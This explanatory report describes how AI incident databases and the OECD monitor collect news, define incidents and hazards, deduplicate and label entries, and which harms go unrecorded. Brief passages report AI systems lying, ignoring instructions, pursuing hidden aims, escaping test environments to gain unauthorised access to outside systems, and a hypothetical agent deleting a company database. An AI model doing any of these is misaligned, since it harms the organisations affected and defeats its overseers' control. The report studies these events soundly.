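# Monitoring AI Incidents, Misuse and Rising Tension Through News and Public Reports

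## What is being monitored, and what can a public report show?

AI incident monitoring means collecting and counting public evidence of harm in which AI played a part. Most of the evidence is news, such as a report that a self-driving bus hit a wall or a company's announcement that it has closed a fraud ring's accounts. Monitors gather these items, work out which ones describe the same event, and sort the events by kind. Similar methods can also track hostility between AI developers and between the states that back them.

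Outsiders depend on this work because they have few other sources. American aviation companies must by law report incidents and accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, but no law required the same for AI when the AI Incident Database, the oldest of the large collections, began. Its editors gathered the first entries from press reports and research literature. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* advises readers to treat the result as a picture of "public incidents", not of everything that has gone wrong in the industry.

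Sean McGregor, a machine-learning engineer, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He later wrote for the database that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of AI failures like the records kept in aviation and nuclear power. The database opened to the public in November 2020, when the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research and civil-society groups, published *When AI Systems Fail*. In 2023 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched its own monitor at the Paris Peace Forum, which uses software to pick out events from a worldwide news feed. Newer schemes go beyond news reports. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information to answer a question, to posts on X about AI systems that seemed to pursue hidden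 aims. Legislators have also begun to require incident reports. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, California passed a narrower law in 2025, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive. By mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1828, and in early December the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

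### Incidents, hazards, near misses and reports

Those two totals differ partly because the organisations count different things. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions. An **AI incident** is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. This broad definition includes psychological harm and damage to a reputation, and it can also cover copyright infringement that happens during training, before anybody has used the system.

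In one clear example, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people on September 2, 2026, over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning software to take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 1824.

An **AI hazard** is an event in which an AI system could plausibly have led to one of the same harms but has not yet done so. The 2025 entries that Mengesha and colleagues examined included three reports of safety tests in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. These tests are evidence of a hazard because a suicidal user who received the same replies might have been in danger, although the testers were not.

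A **near miss** is an event that came close to causing harm, and Perset and Aranda classify it as a hazard. On November 9, 2026, the first day of a trial service in Toyooka, Japan, an autonomous bus with six passengers swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt, so for the people on board this was a near miss. If the collision damaged the wall or the bus, it was also an incident under the OECD definition, which includes harm to property.

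Other sources define these terms differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts near misses as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. A dangerously moving robot qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because then the safeguard worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and it uses "hazard" only for a dangerous condition of the system that exists before any event. Two correct counts of "AI incidents" can therefore differ because they use different definitions. From here on, this report uses the OECD's definitions, except where a source's own count follows another rule.

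A **report** is one article, post or filing about an event. The city of Toyooka's notice suspending the bus service is a report, and a newspaper story about the same crash would be a second report of the same event. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or between four and five reports for each incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The ratio varies by subject. In the paper's analysis, 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles had 565 reports, while 296 with deepfakes (synthetic imitations of real people) had 1,114. Autonomous vehicles had about half as many reports as deepfakes but only about a quarter as many incidents, so counting reports would exaggerate how common autonomous vehicle incidents are relative to deepfake incidents.

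### Failures, misuse and tension

Monitors watch for events that come to light in different ways. In a *failure*, a system does something harmful that its operator did not intend. Someone usually has a reason to complain, so the trace tends to be an injured person, an accident notice or a court file. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. The motion was a court document, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check citations. An equally bad memo that stayed inside the firm would have left no public trace.

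*Misuse* is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. The tool may work exactly as designed, and the people misusing it want to stay hidden. Victims of a scam see the fake video but seldom learn which software produced it. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Public evidence of misuse therefore often comes from whoever caught the culprits, in an indictment or a company's notice describing the accounts it has closed. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. A victim might have noticed the intrusion without being able to tell that Claude was involved.

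An event can be both misuse and a system failure, as when an attacker talks a customer-support chatbot into handing over someone else's account. Atherton and McGregor therefore treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at an event.

*Tension* means hostile or distrustful words and acts between AI developers, or between the states behind them, whether or not anyone is harmed. The evidence consists of statements, lawsuits, export restrictions and sanctions. Much of it is public because those responsible wanted it to be seen. For example, a government that warns a rival generally wants the rival to hear. Evidence of tension is therefore easier to find than evidence of misuse, but it is harder to interpret, since an angry statement may reflect a real change in relations or may only be meant for a domestic audience.

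Incident counts also include items of this sort. In September 2026 China's Minister of State Security warned of AI-driven threats to national security, and the OECD monitor listed the story alongside crashes and scams. The warning may be informative about relations between states, but it isn't a record of harm.

### Who uses the records

The OECD built its monitor to give policymakers real-time evidence for decisions about regulation. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed staff of government safety institutes, companies, universities and civil-society groups, and found that they commonly wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or severe and which matter in a given line of work.

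Safety researchers use the entries as case material. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections, which no research team could easily have found for itself. But every account comes from a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none from a child. Such material is also likely to miss a dependence on a chatbot that builds up over a year, because it rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

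Insurers need an incident rate because they base premiums on expected losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) builds an incident index for this purpose from the AI Incident Database, company disclosures and other public data series, and compares it with the growth of AI use.

Journalists take both stories and statistics from the databases, sometimes with too little caution. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that said deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported on the blog post as a study, under the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

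A single good report can establish that a kind of harm is possible and how it came about. An early entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a social media user who was arrested after a translation system turned their "good morning" into "attack them". Partnership on AI offered the case as a lesson for any company about to launch a translation feature, and the lesson holds however rare such errors are. A report's credibility still depends on its source. The database records public allegations without ruling on each of them, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the OECD does not independently verify the articles in its collection.

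Regulators and insurers mostly want to know how often something happens and whether it is getting worse. For that they need counts, which are much harder to interpret than individual cases.

### What a count is made of

OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a tally by the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the tally passed 300 reported cases of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions, escaping their users' control or otherwise acting harmfully, nearly double the figure for June. The increase could have happened because people gave AI systems twice as much work, or because users became twice as likely to post about what they saw, even if the systems were no more likely to misbehave.

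Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both separate these possibilities, borrowing from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to judge the spread of a disease from incomplete case reports. Their three factors fit into one line:

**recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm is recorded**

*Exposure* is the amount of AI use in which the harm could have occurred, such as miles driven by autonomous cars or conversations with a chatbot. The second factor, the base rate, is what most people mean when they ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The third depends on whether somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public, and on whether a monitor then finds the report. The equation holds by definition, because the third factor is recorded harms divided by all harms, but the numbers to put into it are hard to find.

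Suppose, using invented numbers, that people use a system 10 million times a month, it causes harm 5 times per million uses, and one in ten of those harms reaches a database.

| What changes | Uses per month | Harms per million uses | Chance of being recorded | Actual harms | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 5 | 10% | 50 | **5** |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 5 | 10% | 100 | **10** |
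| The system becomes twice as dangerous | 10 million | 10 | 10% | 100 | **10** |
| Recording becomes twice as likely | 10 million | 5 | 20% | 50 | **10** |
| Use quadruples, danger per use halves | 40 million | 2.5 | 10% | 100 | **10** |

A newspaper reader sees only the last column, where the number of incidents doubles in each of the four rows after the first. In the second row, twice as many people suffer harm, although each use is as safe as before. In the third, the system itself has become less safe, and a regulator might want it off the market. In the fourth, the amount of harm is unchanged but more of it has come to light, which is arguably good news. In the last row, the developer has made the product twice as safe, but the total harm has still doubled. The count also doubles if all three factors rise by only 26 percent each, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is almost exactly 2.

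The equation assumes that each entry stands for one real harm, but in real databases some entries add no harm and others cover many. False positives (items that do not fit the definition) and duplicate entries for the same event both inflate the count. In the other direction, the Taiwanese scam is one incident with more than 20,000 alleged victims, and the Observatory's 300 cases reached the OECD's monitor as a single story. An analyst has to decide whether to count events, victims or harmful conversations, and then choose a matching measure of exposure.

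With the unit fixed and the errors removed, a count gives a minimum for the true number of harms, as Mengesha and colleagues note. How much higher the true number is depends on the chance that a harm is recorded, which outsiders can rarely observe. Autonomous cars in California are an exception, because companies testing them there must report both their collisions and their mileage. Abraham and colleagues used those filings to check what the news-based record had captured.

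## How do incident databases turn news stories into records?

An incident database has to decide whether each news story describes an AI incident and whether the event has already been recorded. Errors in these decisions can add false positives and duplicates to its count. Human editors make both decisions at the AI Incident Database, while the OECD uses language models. The OECD's list is more than ten times as long. Part of that gap comes from how widely each organisation searches, but a good deal of it comes from how each processes the stories it finds.

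### How editors build a record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through an online form. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) thank 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, so a fairly small group had found most of the reports. The submitter enters the source's address, title, author, date and full text, and states whether it documents an incident or an *issue*, the database's word for roughly what the OECD calls a hazard. Submitters also enter the event's incident number if they know it already has one, and otherwise leave the box blank.

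Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to ask of each submission:

1. Did a specific event happen, as opposed to a general trend or risk?
2. Did the event involve an AI system, even if nobody knows which model?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Did someone or something suffer harm, or come close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To answer the third question, an editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Suppose a company collects data on its staff for an AI project, and the data leak because of ordinary mistakes in access control. The editor rejects the story because the AI had no part in the leak. A chatbot outage that inconveniences thousands of people normally fails the fourth question, unless it had a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care.

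The editor then searches the database for the same event, using the names, places and court cases in the story. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editor adds the regulator's notice to the existing incident as a second report. Lawsuits, recalls and apologies are handled the same way. If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and whoever was harmed.

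Each incident also needs a date. Editors use the day the harm happened, or the date of a lawsuit or news story if they cannot establish that day. A crash in 2023 that comes to light in 2026 is counted under 2023, so the totals for past years keep growing.

The database records allegations without ruling on them, so editors put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title until a court, a regulator or the company itself confirms the facts. An allegation that ends in a settlement without an admission stays an allegation. If the premise of a record turns out to be false, for instance because somebody forged the forensic report that identified a video as a deepfake, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the record, or to remove it from the incident collection if nothing still supports the involvement of AI.

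### Events that do not fit into one record

These rules work well for a car crash, but Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and found several recurring kinds of event for which the rules work badly.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process, or when the harm stopped, because many of the children went into foster care. The database has one record for the whole scandal, but an editor could also defend having one for each family.

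Other harms happen repeatedly, and databases don't always record each case separately. Several Tesla crashes have their own entries, but one entry covers a regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Press reports and investigations often group such crashes together without the details an editor would need to separate them. Chatbots make the problem much worse, since even a rare error will affect thousands of people if millions use the system.

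*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a way to record many similar events. The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but none documented a known misidentification, so the editors had not yet recorded an incident. If someone then published every misidentification the system had made, the editors could not write a record for each. Under the proposal, the first would become an incident and each later one a **variant**, an event with the same AI system, the same causes and similar harms. Variants are numbered under their incident, so those of incident 500 would be 500.1, 500.2 and so on.

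Recording a repeated harm as a variant of an existing incident saves editors time, but the incident count then stays flat while the harm recurs. Editors may instead create a new incident when a variant would hide an important difference in place, people or official response. The total therefore depends partly on which repeats editors think deserve their own record.

Campaigns have the opposite effect on the count. The database has entries for broad Russian disinformation efforts against Ukraine and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The October 2026 edition of Atherton and McGregor's guide explicitly allows both kinds of record, linked to each other, if each is useful. That helps a reader looking for the deepfake, but anyone adding up incidents may count some harm twice.

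Paeth and colleagues also describe harms spread across so many people that no individual victim stands out. One incident concerns research suggesting that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. The editors included it as a possible harm to society. The 2026 guide looks stricter, because it classifies a study as an issue if the study reports only a statistical pattern and no identifiable events.

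Finally, some facts are known only inside the company, and a few aren't known to anyone. Logs get lost, and companies update a model without changing its name. Even a complete set of logs may not establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI, because nobody can observe that alternative.

### Software that finds the matching incident

Matching a new report to an old incident takes time, and a missed match creates a duplicate. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help. Their program converts each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares two texts by **cosine similarity**:

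**similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)**

Here A and B are the two lists treated as vectors, and the result is the cosine of the angle between them. It is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings, even if they share few words. For each report, the program ranks all the incidents by similarity and shows an editor the highest-ranked ones.

The researchers used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and held back 475 reports for testing. The best model placed the correct incident among its first three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a traditional keyword method. The best model's rate fell to 77.2% when it was given only titles. In a separate experiment, the researchers added the training reports from oldest to newest. Accuracy was 92.1% with the oldest fifth, dipped to 88.3% as more were added, and reached 95.3% with all of them.

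These figures are impressive, but every report in the test belonged to an incident on the list, and an editor doesn't know in advance whether a report does. The program always returns its closest matches, and the experiment did not test whether it could recognise a new event. The test may also have been easier than real work because editors write incident descriptions from the reports, so some test reports had probably shaped the text that the program had to match. Russo and colleagues leave a trial in the database's daily workflow to future research.

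### How the OECD's software builds a record

The OECD takes its news from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". OECD documentation describes five steps from there:

1. The software retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 a day.
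2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, goes through the event summaries and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify each article in the event, this time from its full text. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and drops out if none of them describes an incident or hazard.
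4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software chooses by the outlets' popularity in their own countries.
5. The software looks for duplicates. It uses cosine similarity to find the ten existing entries closest to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it.

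The vote in step 3 protects against one badly written summary, but it gives every article equal weight. If two early stories describe a dangerous malfunction and a third reports that it injured somebody, the event is labeled a hazard by two votes to one, even though the third story may well be the best informed. Step 4 assigns the severity label only once, when the entry is added, so the label may be out of date if a victim dies later.

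A bigger problem is that the software adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so an arrest, a trial and a verdict months apart could become three entries. The AI Incident Database would record them as one incident with three reports. The duplicate search in step 5 may catch some of these cases, but the OECD does not give its success rate.

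The OECD gives no error rates for the other steps either, but it did publish some for the method it used before November 2024. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, that method used a smaller language model called RoBERTa, which checked single sentences for a pair of names, such as a company and its product, connected by an AI incident. The developers trained it on 766 sentences about incidents and 996 similar-looking sentences about other things. In a test, 89% of the sentences it flagged were about incidents (its *precision*), and it flagged 90% of the incident sentences (its *recall*).

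Those numbers are a poor guide to the live monitor's accuracy, because 245 of the 339 test sentences were about incidents, whereas only a few percent of AI news events are. The published percentages imply that the model wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 other sentences. The developers had picked hard examples, so it would have done better on ordinary news. But when real incidents are rare, even a low error rate can let through as many false events as real ones. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 daily events are real incidents. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly passes only 3% of the other 970 will list 27 real incidents and 29 false ones.

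The November 2024 change also altered the definition of an incident. The old method counted an "unexpected or unintended event" that led to harm, potential harm or a departure from expected performance. The new one uses the OECD's formal definitions of incident and hazard. OECD documentation from September 2025 described the reclassification of older entries as under way, as does the current version. Until the reclassification is finished, any graph that crosses November 2024 may combine two series that measure different things.

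*RiskNet* (2026) shows that a project can check a pipeline of this sort. It describes a dataset built from news with a keyword search and a language model. Three people labelled 2,000 AI-related articles by hand, and the model reached 95.5% precision and 97.2% recall against their labels. The keyword search that ran before the model had found 9,138 (95.6%) of the 9,561 articles that two older databases cited. If the model's recall and the search's 95.6% both hold for the same news, the whole pipeline finds about 93% of relevant articles. *RiskNet* also separates articles about a concrete event from articles that only discuss a risk, a distinction that the OECD's hazard category often blurs.

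### Seventeen entries from one day

On November 13, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed 17 entries dated November 12. More may have been added later, since the software handles events up to four days old. Each entry has a machine-written explanation of its label. According to those explanations, nine entries were incidents and eight were hazards.

| What the entries describe | Number | Label |
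|---|---|---|
| Particular crimes or deceptions: hacking and extortion in Spain, a $400 million cryptocurrency theft, forged documents in South Korea, a deepfake network in Canada, fake crowd pictures in Poland | 5 | Incident |
| Studies and inspections: chatbots that recommend fake shops, wrong matches in British police facial recognition, misogynistic recommendations on Instagram | 3 | Incident |
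| A lawsuit by advocacy groups against five AI companies | 1 | Incident |
| Military and intelligence technology: funding for drone software, a new Israeli cruise missile, Indian spy satellites | 3 | Hazard |
| Suspected cheating with smart glasses in South Korean exams | 2 | Hazard |
| Warnings: a US Federal Reserve governor on jobs and inequality, Indonesian finance companies on cyberattacks | 2 | Hazard |
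| Alleged supply of restricted Nvidia chips to a Chinese AI developer | 1 | Hazard |

Most people would expect to find the five crimes and deceptions on such a list. The Korean forger cheated two victims out of 377 million won and fooled a court with fake evidence. Even here the date is misleading, because the news story reported his seven-year prison sentence and the fraud had happened earlier.

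The other four incidents are harder to count. A study of Instagram's recommendations covers an unknown number of harmful experiences and probably describes a problem that began before the study and continued after it. The lawsuit cites cyberattacks that others had already documented, so the monitor may well have listed some of them before. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an editor would attach the lawsuit to existing incidents where it concerned them and file a study without identifiable events as an issue.

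The language model's hazard labels fit the definition as written. Nothing had gone wrong in any of the three stories. The startup behind the drone software had raised $30 million, the missile had just gone on display, and the central banker had given a warning. But a hazard only has to be something that *could plausibly* lead to harm, and an AI-guided missile with a 453-kilogram warhead certainly could. "Plausibly" excludes very little, so the number of hazards depends heavily on how much the press writes about weapons, surveillance and the economy. The AI Incident Database requires a specific event with harm or a narrow escape, so it would exclude all three stories.

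The two exam entries are a more straightforward failure, because the duplicate search did not merge them even though they have the same date, country and technology. One covers suspicions about smart glasses in the tax accountants' and law school exams, along with the government's promise of zero tolerance. The other covers the allegations about the tax accountants' exam. The government's response did not create a separate hazard, although it was arguably a separate piece of news.

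### What do 19,000 entries amount to?

The OECD's methodology page gives two different figures for how fast the list grows. The main text puts the result of the daily analysis at "around 10 AI incidents or hazards", while a note further down gives an average of 30. Both figures were already on the page in September 2025, and the page does not explain the difference. One may be older than the other. The list's actual growth is closer to the higher figure. It grew from about 19,011 entries on November 13, 2026 to about 19,565 in early December, or roughly 26 a day.

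*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares real incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. To identify distinct events that did harm, the researchers took the OECD's entries as of September 8, 2026, and removed those in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed to the harm. They then grouped entries about the same event and combined the result with the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, another hand-curated collection.

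They ended up with 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the two curated collections and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. When the OECD and a curated collection had both recorded an event, the researchers credited it to the curated collection, so the OECD's list contains between 6,129 and 9,001 distinct harmful events. At the growth rate above, the list would have had about 17,000 entries in September, so distinct harmful events made up between a third and about half of it.

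That is still several times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database holds, so the OECD's automated search finds many that volunteers and editors have not recorded. The total could fairly be described as "19,000 news events that language models judged relevant to AI harm". Calling it "19,000 AI incidents" is wrong even by the OECD's own definitions, because it includes hazards.

Merging databases without this sort of cleaning adds more duplicates. The Austrian newspaper Heute reported on ai-incidents.eu, a register that a company in Düsseldorf launched with 25,824 records from seven collections, including the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and a list of court cases with AI-invented citations. As the newspaper points out, several records can describe the same event. A lawyer's fake citation could easily appear in all three of the collections named here. The register may be useful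 for searching, but its record count is not an estimate of how many incidents have occurred.

### How reliable are machine-made labels?

Many users want only part of a database, such as the incidents that killed somebody, and they depend on labels to find it. People can do the labelling, as the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page describes for a set of labels designed by researchers at Georgetown University. Two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review their work, and a random selection goes through a further check before publication. This process is slow, and in 2024 only 214 of the 750 or so incidents had these labels. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that nearly all records had basic fields such as title, date and deployer, while the more analytical labels were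 patchy.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to process every incident in the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model rates each incident from its reports in 13 categories of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm. Each category has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a user cannot tell a trivial financial loss from none. One incident can score in several categories, so adding the categories together counts it more than once. The scale does not cover harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

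MIT states that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. An article with the details is due to follow, but until then the claim is hard to interpret, because experts may not agree very often. A model that matches them is excellent if two experts give the same severity rating in 95% of cases, but only as good as a person if they do so in 65%. Paeth and colleagues report that the Georgetown annotators differed even with detailed definitions, partly because of their cultural and personal experience. Intangible harms were especially difficult. MIT advises users to treat trends in the ratings as indicative and to check them by other means.

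Some labels are also much easier to assign than others. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the same incidents and measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.88 and 0.90 over three runs for the type of risk, and between 0.66 and 0.84 for the organisation that had deployed the system. The OECD's old software got the type of harm right only 57% of the time.

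A good average can hide a category in which most labels are wrong. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a program that sorted incidents into the ten security risks on a list from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. In the two best categories, 93% of the incidents the program put there belonged, compared with 13% in the worst. The precision check covered only security incidents, so the program's accuracy on the other AI harms in the collection was unknown.

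### Two databases on the same subject

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases for incidents that affected workers and found 600 in the OECD's monitor and 57 in the AI Incident Database. The two numbers come from quite different procedures, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is badly wrong.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
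|---|---|---|
| Where | United States | Worldwide |
| When | January 2023 to August 1, 2024 | All incidents up to August 1, 2024 |
| How Ledford selected them | Automatic label "workers" | Keyword search, then reading by hand |
| Future threats | Included (35% of the total) | Excluded |
| Result | 600 | 57 |

The OECD let users filter incidents by affected group, so Ledford selected "workers". The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their reports for seven terms, such as "hiring", "workplace" and "worker death". This returned about 126 incidents. Ledford then read the matching reports and kept an incident only if AI had already contributed to harm or risk for people at work. Ledford excluded speculation and stories about hiring and firing inside AI companies.

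The differences in place and time should have favoured the AI Incident Database, because its search covered the whole world and every year. Future threats explain some of the gap, but removing them still leaves about 390 entries in the OECD's monitor. Mislabelling probably explains more. The monitor was using its old software, which was right only 69% of the time when it named the group an incident had harmed. It also used "workers" for both the engineers who build AI systems and the people whose jobs AI changes. The seven keywords must also have missed some relevant incidents in the AI Incident Database. All six incidents found with "scheduling" were relevant, but only a third of the 33 found with "compensation" had to do with labour.

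Ledford examined whether policymakers could use these databases to understand the risks to workers and concluded that they could not. Entertainment also seemed to be overrepresented in the OECD's figures, which covered a period when the Hollywood strikes were generating news about AI and creative work. In the arts and entertainment category, 70% of the entries that involved workers were about harm that had not happened yet.

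## Which events are reported, and which go missing?

Nobody can count an incident that left no public trace, and most harms probably leave none. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route from a harm to a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, make a record that survives, and disclose it. The database's editors or software then have to capture the report, and the event has to fit the database's scope. The chance of passing all six filters is the third factor in the equation for a recorded count.

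### Six filters between a harm and a database

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Some of the events were hard to overlook, such as when a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reportedly drove onto a flooded road and the water swept it away. People are much less likely to notice when software gives someone a bad score. In another entry, hiring tools from the company Eightfold allegedly scored job applicants for employers in secret. An applicant with an unfairly low score would probably have received an ordinary rejection and suspected nothing.

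Harm is easy to attribute to an AI system when users know they are dealing with one, as when ChatGPT gives someone dangerous advice. It is harder when the software is one part of a complicated procedure. In May 2023, a patient had a stroke during sinus surgery. The AI Incident Database added the case only three years later, with the allegation that an AI-enabled navigation system had contributed. Strokes have many other possible causes, so a similar case in which nobody suspected the software would never have been recorded as an AI incident.

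People also blame AI wrongly. In March 2026 the chatbot Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. Anyone who believed Grok could have reported a deepfake incident that never happened.

A lawyer who files a brief with invented citations leaves a record of the mistake in the court's archive. Atherton's list has 19 entries about errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal documents, but only 11 about chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. Private conversations with chatbots surely far outnumber lawyers' court filings, but a user can delete a conversation, which may leave nothing for a journalist or a court to examine.

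Even a well-documented harm can stay secret. Mengesha and colleagues expect a fatal collision to become public if a regulator investigates it, whereas a government may suppress a terrorism-related incident for national security reasons. Companies also have many ordinary reasons to stay silent. If a coding agent deletes a firm's database and staff restore it from a backup, telling customers would only embarrass the firm.

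Disclosure can also come late. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed them in late July, so anyone who counted the spring's incidents in June would have missed them.

Whether an incident gets recorded depends heavily on who reads about it. Mengesha and colleagues found that most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to come across, although some set up alerts or search in other languages. A story in a large English-language newspaper will probably reach one of these contributors, but a story on an Albanian-language website may not, even if it is widely read in its own country.

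Finally, the event has to fit the database's definition. A death that an AI system clearly caused fits every database's definition, but a service failure may fit only some. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all went down at about the same time. The OECD listed the outages because they harmed users' ability to access the services (*Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, 2026). The AI Incident Database normally excludes such outages. The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope, because it also accepts controversies about AI. In May 2024, it had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), though the difference in scope may explain only part of that gap.

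The chances of passing each filter multiply, so modest differences at each one can produce a large difference in the database. Suppose that each of the six filters passes 90% of the events that reach it for one kind of harm, and 70% for another. The database would then include 53% of the first kind (0.9⁶) and 12% of the second (0.7⁶). If the two harms were equally common, it would hold about four and a half times as many cases of the first.

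Mengesha and colleagues expect slow, diffuse harms to people with few resources to be the least likely to be reported. They imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. None of the residents can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

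### What the press notices

Since most reports in the databases are news articles, journalists' interests affect what the databases contain. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They started with 1.2 million articles, kept those from national outlets whose political leaning a fact-checking website had rated, and managed to download 42,853 of them, from 27 countries. GPT-4o found 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and sorted the effects into categories.

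About half of these articles (50.6%) covered societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation. About a third (32.9%) covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Only 8.3% covered unsafe content, such as sexual deepfakes and hate speech, and 1.9% covered environmental damage.

Economic risks appeared in a quarter of the articles, but Atherton put only five of the 148 new database entries (3%) under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. The articles and entries cover different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from the scope filter, since an article about jobs that AI may destroy in ten years describes no event that an editor could record.

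Coverage also varied by region, with unsafe content appearing in 15.6% of the articles from the Middle East and 6.2% of those from Asia. Such content may have done more harm in the Middle East, or Asian newspapers may have been less willing to write about it. The study had no independent count of harms, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Coverage also varied with outlets' politics. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles versus 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). Outlets that the website rated as least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk. A monitor that added partisan newspapers to its feed could therefore find more reports of AI risk even if the risks themselves had not changed.

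Small differences in these figures deserve little weight. The researchers could not download about three quarters of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls, and their sample contains nothing from Latin America. In a check on 1,060 human-labelled effects, GPT-4o put 14.6% into a wrong and irrelevant category.

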